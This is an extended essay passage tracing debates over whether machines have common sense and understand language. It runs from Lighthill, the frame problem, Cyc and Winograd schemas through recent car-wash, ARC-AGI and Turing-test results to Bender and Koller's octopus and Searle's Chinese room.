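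Michie disagreed, and the history of neural networks supports him. Psychologists and computer scientists developed the training methods together in the 1980s, partly as a theory of how the mind works. By 1996 banks were using networks descended from LeCun's to read cheques. An idea had moved from Lighthill's category C to his category A through the kind of bridge he thought had failed. Lighthill was partly right that the field would be split by 1997, but the specialities have come back together since 2017, because the same basic design of network now translates, transcribes speech and reads handwriting.

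In Britain, Lighthill may also have helped cause the division of the field that he forecast. Michie writes that the collapse of funding drove most of the country's trained AI researchers overseas. But the forecast covered the whole world, and British cuts could not have divided the much larger American field.

### The forecasts for 2000

Lighthill's best prediction was about general systems. He agreed with people who had studied the work on problem solving that it was unrealistic to expect, before the end of the 20th century, "highly generalised systems" that could learn or organise themselves and handle a large knowledge base effectively. This proved right, and in 2000 some programs could learn and others held large stores of knowledge, but none combined the two across many subjects. Large language models that could do so arrived about twenty years later, which does not contradict Lighthill,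 because he refused to speculate about anything after 2000.

Scientists whom Lighthill described as "able and respected" had sent him letters with forecasts very different from his own. They mentioned "an all-purpose intelligence on a human-scale knowledge base" as a possibility for the 1980s and wrote of machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill and colleagues do not name the letter writers. Neither development happened by its forecast date, so Lighthill's forecast about general intelligence was much better than theirs.

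McCarthy admitted that his own side had encouraged such hopes. He wrote in his review that every so often someone invented a general scheme, such as the General Problem Solver, believed any kind of knowledge would fit into it, and published predictions on that basis. He also complained of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which researchers got a computer to do something new and announced it without explaining how the program worked or what anyone could learn from it.

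But McCarthy did not accept that slow progress was a reason to stop. In a televised debate with Lighthill in 1973, he pointed out that physicists had studied turbulence, a subject close to Lighthill's own speciality, for a hundred years without fully understanding it. According to McCarthy's *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (1990), Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too. Other researchers kept studying it and made considerable advances.

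By 1990 McCarthy thought that machines might need "between 5 years and 500 years" to match human performance in every domain. He gave such a wide range because nobody had yet identified some of the fundamental problems, and many of those he did know about concerned common sense.

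## Commonsense reasoning

McCarthy and the computer scientist Patrick Hayes had run into one of these problems in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, in a formal logic, that a plan would reach its goal. Such a program needs statements about what each action changes, and far more statements about what each action leaves unchanged.

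### The frame problem

The frame problem is that a program reasoning by logic has to be told what each action leaves unchanged. In Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998), pressing a lamp's switch changes whether it is lit, and selling the lamp changes who owns it. A program that has only these two facts can't conclude that a lit lamp is still lit after the sale, because that doesn't follow logically from them. In their example of making a phone call, McCarthy and Hayes had to add that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. With *m* actions and *n* properties, a programmer may need up to *m* × *n* such statements. A hundred actions and a thousand properties could require up to 100,000, nearly all of them too obvious to say aloud.

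A natural remedy is to have the program assume that as little as possible changes. In the 1980s Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed how this can go wrong. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. People conclude that the man dies. But a program that looks for the story with the fewest changes finds two: either the gun stays loaded and the man dies, or the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the man survives. Each story contains one change after the loading, so the program has no basis for choosing the sensible one.

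A later solution, by the logician Raymond Reiter, uses one rule for each property, which covers everything that can change it:

lit afterwards = (the action lights the lamp) or (the lamp was lit before, and the action does not put it out)

Each rule lists the actions that change one property, and the property stays the same after any other action. A lit lamp therefore stays lit when it is sold, and a loaded gun stays loaded while someone waits. A thousand properties now need a thousand rules instead of 100,000 statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

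### Knowing which facts matter

Philosophers also used the term "frame problem" for a larger difficulty that Reiter's rules don't address, which is how to work out what is relevant in daily life, where nobody has decided it in advance. Someone who writes rules about a lamp has already decided that the lamp, its switch and its owner are worth keeping track of.

Dennett illustrated this in 1984 with a story about three robots. The first has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon and comes out too. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. It has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is still working through other consequences, when the bomb goes off. They build a third that ignores irrelevant consequences, but it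 is still outside the room, identifying thousands of them to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

In 1972 Dreyfus had turned this difficulty into an argument against thinking machines. He argued that a fact matters only in a situation. Rain matters to someone planning a picnic but not to someone adding up a bill, so a machine must recognise its situation before it can tell which facts are relevant. If the situation is just another list of facts, the machine must know the wider situation to decide which facts belong on the list, and so on. Dreyfus concluded that no store of facts, however large, would be enough. He thought people escape the regress because they are always in a situation already.

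The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the problem broader. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, call his version "the loosest and grandest reinterpretation of all". Fodor called it "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He also invented a property to show that assuming most things stay the same is more problematic than it looks. A particle is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's refrigerator is on. When he switches it on, every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon, so a trivial action changes countless facts. People ignore such "kooky facts", but Fodor thought that nobody could say formally what makes them kooky.

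The argument has a gap as a proof about machines, because people don't consider every relevant fact either. Papert had already found the same gap in Dreyfus's racetrack example. A hurried person might make the first robot's mistake.

The argument also assumes that a machine keeps its knowledge as separate facts and must pick out the relevant ones before using them. Programs worked that way in 1972, but large language models don't search a list of facts, so they can't get stuck like the second and third robots. They can still give the wrong fact too much weight, as the first robot did, and current models tend to fail this way.

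### Cyc

In 1984 the AI researcher Douglas Lenat set out to build something close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had called chimerical. His project, Cyc, employed people to write everyday knowledge in formal logic, such as that people stop buying things after they die. They sorted the statements into contexts, so that "Dracula is a vampire" could be true in fiction without implying that vampires exist.

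Lenat hoped that within about a decade Cyc would know enough to learn the rest by reading. It never reached that point, though it found some commercial uses. By the time Lenat died in 2023, it contained tens of millions of statements. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* calls the results "rather unimpressive" given the huge resources that went into the project, and adds that stored knowledge is no help unless a machine can also apply it to real problems.

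Cyc was by far the most serious attempt to build common sense from hand-written facts, and it failed, as Dreyfus's argument implied it would. Its failure doesn't prove that such facts could never be enough, since a defender can always say that the project needed more of them.

### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that he thought only a program with common sense could pass. It consisted of pairs of sentences like this:

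The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," "it" is the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" is the suitcase. As with Bar-Hillel's box in the pen, readers use what they know about sizes and don't notice the ambiguity. Levesque named such pairs Winograd schemas, after a similar example in the 1972 thesis of Terry Winograd, whose blocks program Lighthill had admired.

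The design was meant to rule out shortcuts. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of pairs that broke the rules. In one, women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic. A program could solve it just by knowing that pills don't get pregnant. In another, a racecar passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast or so slow. That pair broke the rules because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The examiners would use only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that ignored the changed word, for example by always picking the noun nearest the pronoun, would score about 50 percent.

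Good schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour.

The only Winograd schema contest took place in 2016. In a preliminary round before the schemas, six programs had to work out what 60 pronouns from ordinary texts referred to. The best got 58 percent right. Most of the others relied on hand-written knowledge, but their developers had supplied only what the published examples needed, and these programs did no better than chance on new ones.

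Language models then made rapid progress on the problem. A model can replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and choose the version to which it assigns the higher probability. Researchers also trained models further on many similar questions. On a standard set of 273 sentences, the best score rose from 72.5 percent in May 2019 to 90.1 percent that November. People score about 95 percent.

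### Whether the test measured common sense

Hofstadter had predicted this outcome in February 2011, when he wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. He did not assume that resolving pronouns would need general intelligence, as he had wrongly assumed about chess.

One objection to the high scores is that some items could be solved by word association, which the rules were meant to prevent. In one example, a tree falls through a roof and "it" needs to be either repaired or removed, depending on the version. People talk about repairing roofs much more often than repairing trees. Other researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273. These can't explain much of the result, because a program that solved all 37 by word association and guessed the rest would get about 155 right, or 57 percent.

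The more serious objection is that the answers had leaked into the models' training data. Language models learn from web text, where the schemas had been available for years and hundreds of articles had quoted the trophy sentence. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues attributed the apparent progress to leakage, leftover patterns like the one about the roof, and lenient marking. When they corrected for these, the models' scores fell significantly. One stricter method gives credit only for getting both sentences of a pair right, so a program that always answers "the trophy" scores zero instead of 50 percent.

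Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus, concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, but not an adequate test of common sense. They wrote that commonsense reasoning "still stands as one of the major challenges facing AI". This was a fair description of AI in 2022. In 2020 Marcus and Davis had given the language model GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who accidentally pours a little grape juice into some cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued it with the person drinking the mixture and dying.

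Marcus and Davis were too pessimistic about how much the method would improve. They wrote that solving the trophy sentence was "not even guaranteed to be progress" towards a reliable solution of the larger problem, but larger models trained on more text became much better at everyday questions of all kinds. Marcus and Davis also suggested harder tests, such as reading a long document and answering questions about it freely, or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Models now do both every day, at least when the task can be done on a computer. It is harder to show that they have the *reliable* common sense Marcus and Davis also asked for.

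Other researchers responded to the high scores by writing much larger tests and using programs to remove the easy items. For HellaSwag (2019), they generated wrong endings to short everyday descriptions and kept those that the models of the time mistook for the right ones. People chose the right ending about 95 percent of the time, and the best models less than half the time. In 2023 GPT-4 matched the human score. The test was flawed too. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that later researchers found ungrammatical choices in it, and that models often picked the same answer even when irrelevant text replaced the description.

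*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) finds that scores on commonsense tests do not consistently predict how well models do on related tasks, such as understanding indirect requests. A high score on one of these tests is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of commonsense reasoning.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four told him to walk. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the post drew 943 comments on a technology forum, where people connected it with McCarthy and Hayes's frame problem. The connection fits, since the models had overlooked that walking leaves the car where it is.

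The software company Opper then asked 53 models the question ten times each. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that five were right every time and 33 were never right. One model had answered "drive" on an earlier trial because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. Opper also asked 10,000 people, and 71.5 percent chose to drive. More than a quarter of people got it wrong, so a single mistake on this question doesn't show that a machine lacks common sense.

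A correct answer doesn't show much either, because a model might answer "drive" to every question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, used pairs of questions to deal with this, as Levesque had. If the person is going to the car wash only to buy a gift card, the right answer changes to "walk". In each of their 100 pairs, one version has an unstated requirement, and a small edit removes it in the other. A model's score is the share of trials with the requirement in which it takes the requirement into account, minus the share of trials without it in which it answers as if the requirement still applied, so a model that always answers "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0.

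| | Acts on the requirement when it applies | Acts on it when it doesn't | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

The human score is somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues kept only pairs on which their raters mostly agreed. Even so, one model matched it and several came close. The models' usual mistake was excessive caution, the opposite of the original car-wash error.

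To study how the error arises, Li and colleagues also measured how strongly seven models with downloadable weights favoured "walk" over "drive" as the distance to the car wash increased from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Distance should make no difference, since the car has to be there. But the preference changed with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, with an overall shift towards driving. Six models favoured walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. They had treated a strict requirement as one more consideration to weigh against the others. A network that weighs everything at once avoids the endless search for relevant facts, but as a result it can make this kind of error.

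In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that sound reasonable and contain plenty of numbers but can't work, such as a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon or to refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, rejected only 54.8 percent of them. Some models noticed the problem but carried on anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 86 percent of the cases where it noticed. The models usually knew the relevant facts when asked about them without the distracting task, so the fault lay in applying that knowledge. The results don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose requests that had fooled a strong model. The paper also gives no human score for comparison.

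Training models to reason step by step can make them worse at some everyday inferences. If a neighbour offers a teenager $20 to mow the lawn, both understand that the teenager won't be paid without mowing it, although the offer doesn't strictly imply that. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) tests cases where ordinary reasoning departs from formal logic, and finds that reasoning models often do worse on them than comparable models without that training.

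Newer models have mostly closed the gap with people on general tests of commonsense reasoning. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7 percent. Claude Fable, released in June 2026, scored 81.9 percent, and Tabbit, a website that tracks such results, lists 86.6 percent for its successor, Fable 5.1. The human and model scores are best treated as a tie, because each person answered 25 questions and their average could easily be off by two or three points.

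### ARC-AGI

Leaked answers are less of a worry in ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language and little knowledge beyond ideas such as objects and counting. The organisers keep the test puzzles private.

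The second version, ARC-AGI-2, stayed difficult for machines for less than two years. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual contest, where programs must run offline on limited hardware, rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one strong entry, in which several copies of an open language model write small programs that might transform the grids, test them on the examples and revise the answers.

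The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. A player has to find out what each action changes, what it leaves unchanged and what counts as winning, which makes each game a small version of the frame problem. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game and that the best AI systems scored below 1 percent.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the score depends heavily on what the model can remember. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes, while a setup called the provider adapter also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next. Two settings of this kind had already tripled an earlier model's score, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

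| Model | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

People who take the tests remember why they made their last move, so the scores of models that keep their earlier reasoning are the better comparison with human performance. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, thinks a future AGI should be able to do them with only notes, however.

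The human figure of 100 percent means that some people solved each game, not that everyone did. In one game listed in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, only two of twelve people finished all six levels.

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even when they succeeded. About six months later, GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning kept, used fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize doesn't consider the result proof of AGI, since the games are small, have fixed rules and always have a definite solution, which everyday problems often lack.

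### Rarely wrong, or never strangely wrong

"Machines lack common sense" can mean that they often get everyday questions wrong. In that sense, the claim no longer holds for written questions, which the best models answer about as well as an ordinary adult. These models are about level with people on SimpleBench and on Li's pairs, and they learn the rules of unfamiliar games faster than most people do. Bar-Hillel's toy box and Dreyfus's riddle also required the ability of an ordinary adult.

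It can also mean that machines make mistakes no sensible adult would make. By that standard, machines still lacked common sense in mid-2026, when one of the best models available would help plan a trip to the petrol station for an electric car. Nobody has yet published results from the same tests on the strongest models of December. Strange mistakes matter even when they are rare, because they are hard to anticipate and every copy of a model is likely to make the same ones. A second opinion will usually correct the 28.5 percent of people who get the car wash question wrong, but asking the same model again often won't help, since 33 of the 53 models tested were wrong all ten times.

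Marcus and Davis asked for reliability, so their claim still holds on this stricter reading. Fodor mainly complained that nobody could explain how a mind finds what is relevant. Language models don't resolve that complaint, because their developers can't fully explain how the models find what is relevant either.

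## Conversation and the question of meaning

People who deny that machines can use language often claim both that a machine cannot hold a conversation or answer a question as a person would, and that a machine that does these things still doesn't understand a word. Anyone can test the first claim by talking to a machine. The second concerns what lies behind the machine's performance, so a critic can keep making it after losing the argument about the first.

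Dreyfus's 1965 claim was about performance. He listed translating natural language among the activities that no program could perform, because it depends on context that nobody has spelled out. Ordinary conversation depends on such context at least as much. In *What Computers Can't Do*, he wrote that Turing's typed-conversation game, whatever philosophers might think of it, gave builders of thinking machines a suitable goal and their critics a suitable standard. He died in April 2017, less than two months before Google researchers published the network design behind current language models.

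### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argued that a system that learns only from form, the observable part of language such as marks on a page, can never learn meaning. They defined meaning as the pairing of expressions with the communicative intents that people can use them to convey, and understanding as getting from the expression to the intent. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across, and it concerns something outside language. They argued that a language model, which they defined as any system trained only to predict text, sees many expressions but never an intent, so it cannot learn which intents go with which expressions.

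The 2020 paper "Climbing towards NLU" illustrates its argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well. When A describes a catapult for coconuts, the octopus gets away with "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help.

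Bender and Koller tried the bear problem on GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it the start of a story in which a man with some sticks asks a survivalist for advice, and printed its first five continuations. In one, the survivalist tells him to punch the bear and run to the store, and in another, to place the sticks over his head so that his heart will stop and he will feel no fear. When they had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals", four continuations gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any language model that learns from text alone.

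The claim about arithmetic was already false when they presented the paper in July 2020. In late May, OpenAI had published its results for GPT-3, which had also learned only by predicting text. After seeing solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got all its two-digit additions right and about 80 percent of its three-digit ones. OpenAI's researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 can't have remembered most of the answers.

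Current chatbots also give usable advice about the bear, such as to stop running, back away slowly and hold up the sticks to look larger. This is a less direct test of the argument, because developers train these chatbots on much more than raw text, including people's ratings of their answers and, in many cases, images. Bender and Koller exempted such systems, writing that a system might learn meaning from text combined with data that connect the text to the world, to the extent that those data reflect what speakers intend.

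Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could not keep giving sensible replies without learning meaning, because people constantly have new things to say and it would need to "memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This is wrong because a finite procedure can handle endless new cases. GPT-3, for example, added numbers it had never seen added. Bar-Hillel had made the same mistake about the facts that people know.

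Bender and Koller left unclear whether they would accept good answers as evidence of understanding. They predicted that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", and they attributed GPT-2's bad answers to its ignorance of meaning. By that reasoning, good answers should count as evidence against such ignorance. But *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate, describes their scenarios as "illustrative, not diagnostic". Bender and Koller also discussed programs that learn to translate without seeing any translated sentences. They wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. In *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna, Bender still denied that chatbots understand language.

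### An object on a table

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that no language model, however powerful, would ever learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He believed this was so obvious that no text explains it. In the same interview, *Dark Matter of Intelligence and Self-Supervised Learning*, he said that the most intelligent AI systems had less common sense than a house cat.

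By early 2023, chatbots that had learned from text alone were answering the question about the table correctly. Current models can also handle versions with different answers, predicting that a marble will roll and that a glass will topple if someone jerks the table hard. LeCun was probably right that people seldom write down the rule, but they write many sentences that depend on it, about bumped tables, spilled coffee and waiters carrying trays of glasses. A network can learn the rule from such sentences, as it learns the sizes of pens and boxes.

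LeCun kept his general view. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes. He compared this with 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. By this count the child has had fifty times as much data. But the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from them, because most of what the eye sees is nearly the same as what it saw a moment before. Children born blind also learn, without this visual data, that things on a table move with it.

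Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reports that in May 2025 LeCun was still saying that "just scaling up LLMs" would never produce human-level AI. His claim is limited to that method, since in the 2022 interview he said there was "no question" that machines would eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. His mistake about the table shows that he underestimated what a network can learn from text, but it doesn't refute his wider claim about LLMs, which covers planning and physical skill as well as language.

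### Too stubborn to talk to

*The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), by the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, then a director of AI at a technology company, said that programs like ChatGPT "may well predict" that "John is too stubborn to talk to" means John won't talk to other people. The sentence means that other people can't reason with John. A program that worked by analogy might get this wrong because "John ate an apple" can be shortened to "John ate", which means that he ate something or other. If the program treated "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill" the same way, it would conclude that, without "Bill", the sentence means John is too stubborn to talk to someone or other.

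A reader tested this in an online discussion of the essay, *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023). ChatGPT said the sentence meant that John is unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions, which fits the correct reading. Chomsky had been using the example since the 1980s, so it may have been in ChatGPT's training data. A better test is a new sentence such as "The goat is too bad-tempered to milk". Current models correctly interpret this to mean that nobody can milk the goat, not that the goat refuses to milk anything.

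The words "may well" make the prediction a weak one, and Chomsky and colleagues would not have accepted a correct answer as evidence of intelligence. They wrote that prediction without explanation is "pseudoscience" even when it succeeds. They thought that intelligence means explaining why things are so and what could not be so, and that these programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax". Current models can explain that John is the person being talked to in the short sentence, and that adding "Bill" makes John the one who would do the talking. A sceptic could reply that the models have read linguists' explanations. To rule this out, Gašper Beguš and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley invented small languages and asked models to work out their sound rules. In 2025 they reported that OpenAI's o1 did this well.

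The essay also claims that people are born with a grammar that limits which languages they can learn, while these programs learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim about programs by training small versions of GPT-2 on altered English. One version had its words shuffled, and another put a verb's ending four words after the verb, which no known human language does. The networks learned ordinary English more easily than the altered kinds. Later experiments with other artificial languages gave mixed results, so the claim is doubtful as a general rule but not disproved.

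The essay is less sweeping than its title suggests. It says that the day when machines surpass human minds "may come", but not while programs like ChatGPT dominate the field. This was another claim about a particular method of building AI, and the parts of it about English sentences have proved wrong.

### The Turing test

In Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The criterion is whether judges go wrong as often as they would in a parlour game where a man pretends to be a woman. Turing also forecast that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction was separate from the test, though people often treat the figure as the pass mark.

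Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the best-known version of the Turing test. They released their results in March 2025 and published them in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). They recruited 126 students and 158 people from an online survey site. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes on a split screen, then said which was the person. Some of the language models received only a basic instruction about the test, while others also received instructions to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns a person's statements back into questions.

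*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) also reports the results of a later round, in which 205 new participants had fifteen minutes. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. Judges who could not tell the difference would do so about 50 percent of the time.

| System | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
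| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human to the judges more often than the real people did. Turing predicted that a machine would win at least 30 percent of the time, and GPT-4.5 did so even without the persona, about 25 years later than he expected.

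The persona made so much difference because the test rewards seeming ordinary. Judges mostly made small talk, and they tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person, so a model that answers every question fluently is easier to identify as a machine. Bergen told Dolan that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". ELIZA has almost no ability to follow a conversation, so its 23 percent shows how lenient the judges could be. The language models' lead over ELIZA in the same conditions is therefore better evidence of conversational ability than their scores alone.

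A Finnish experiment gave similar results in a much smaller language. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games in which judges used their knowledge of Finnish language and culture to find the machine. The researchers had expected the judges to do better than chance. At the end, the judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. The model passed by the criterion the researchers had set in advance. But with so few games, the result is also compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time in the long run.

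*Who are you?* describes a much larger experiment, in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot and guessed which it was. They were right in 68 percent of all games but in only 60 percent of those with a bot. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests of 37 AI systems on six tasks, including conversation, word association and image captioning. The title of their paper, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, implies that some gap remains.

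None of these experiments gave expert judges hours to question a machine. In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. The rules of the bet come close to that standard, giving each of three judges two hours with every candidate. Kapor's prediction can't be confirmed before the deadline. The broader claim that machines can't converse as people do no longer holds for typed conversations of up to fifteen minutes, at the level of an ordinary adult. Judges can no longer identify a machine by testing it on pronouns like those in the Winograd schemas, which programs once failed to interpret.

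### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument about understanding in 1980, in "Minds, Brains, and Programs". He was responding to programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, which answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger would say no, though the story doesn't include that detail. Some researchers said that a program literally understood the story if it answered such questions correctly. Searle called this view "strong AI".

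Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in Chinese stories and questions. He compares the shapes of the characters with those in the rulebook, follows its instructions and passes out other characters. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand any of the stories. He later set out his reasoning in steps:

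1. A computer program is purely formal: it operates on symbols according to their shapes, not their meanings.
2. Minds have contents: thoughts are about things such as hamburgers.
3. Manipulating symbols by their shapes is not enough to give them meaning.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough to have a mind.

Searle uses the room to support step 3. In it he runs the program, so if running it were enough to understand Chinese, he would understand Chinese.

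The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. No single brain cell understands English either. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But the memorised program might still produce a second mind that uses the same brain. Searle would say in English that he knew no Chinese, while the same brain could answer questions about the hamburger in Chinese. He found the idea of a second mind absurd, but his own ignorance of Chinese isn't an argument against it.

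The robot reply is that the symbols lack meaning because the room has no contact with the world. If the computer controlled a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for "hamburger" would be connected to hamburgers. Searle pointed out that this reply gives up the claim that running a program is enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot's head, where some of the symbols come from a camera and others move the arms. He would still only be matching shapes, without knowing what they meant. The systems reply applies here too, since Searle is again only one part of the robot.

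LeCun called the Chinese room argument "ridiculous" in 2022. His interviewer then described the room to listeners as a giant lookup table, with a stored answer for everything anyone might say. That table comes from a different thought experiment, by the philosopher Ned Block. No one could build it, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of a hundred words, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The rulebook in Searle's room can be any program, including a neural network, whose arithmetic a person could do by hand given enough time.

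### Why no conversation could settle it

Good answers support the view that a machine understands only if they are more likely from a machine that understands than from one that doesn't:

odds after = odds before × P(good answers | it understands) / P(good answers | it doesn't)

Searle assumed from the start that the Chinese room answers as well as a native speaker without understanding anything. The probability of good answers is then 1 whether or not the room understands, so good answers don't change the odds that it does. No improvement in chatbots could refute him, because even if a machine could translate, converse and do every office job, he could consistently say that it understood nothing. His claim is untestable in the sense used here, and it implies no limit on what machines will be able to do.

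Bender and Koller noted that Searle assumed symbol manipulation could produce perfect answers, whereas they denied that a system trained only on form could get that far. This made their claim bolder than his and easier to disprove.

The best evidence for understanding comes from looking inside networks. Around 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on written records of the board game Othello. It saw only lists of moves, was never told that there was a board, and had the sole task of predicting a legal next move. The researchers could read the position of the discs from the network's internal numbers. When they altered those numbers as though a disc had changed colour, the network usually chose moves that were legal in the altered position. It had learned from form alone to keep track of the board that the moves described, and it used that information to predict moves.

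Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, and knowing where the discs are takes much less understanding than knowing what a hamburger is. But the experiment contradicts the idea that a system that predicts sequences can learn only which symbols tend to occur together. Many current models also learn from images and sound, and from running the programs they write, so the argument about learning from form alone no longer describes their training.

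The most persuasive case on the other side starts with the listener rather than with machines' mistakes, which later models may stop making. Bender and Koller stressed that people automatically reconstruct what a speaker must have meant, even when nobody meant anything. In their story, A finds the octopus's "Cool idea" meaningful because she supplies all the meaning herself. People who grew attached to ELIZA in the 1960s did the same. If listeners supply the meaning, their impression that a chatbot understands them is poor evidence that it does.

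Searle added that a simulation of a thing usually isn't the thing itself. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, so he saw no reason to think that a computer simulating understanding actually understands. Defenders of machine understanding reply that some simulations are the real thing. A computer that simulates adding has added, and a program that simulates a chess player can win a real game. The two sides disagree about whether understanding, like rain, depends on what something is made of or, like addition, only on what it does.

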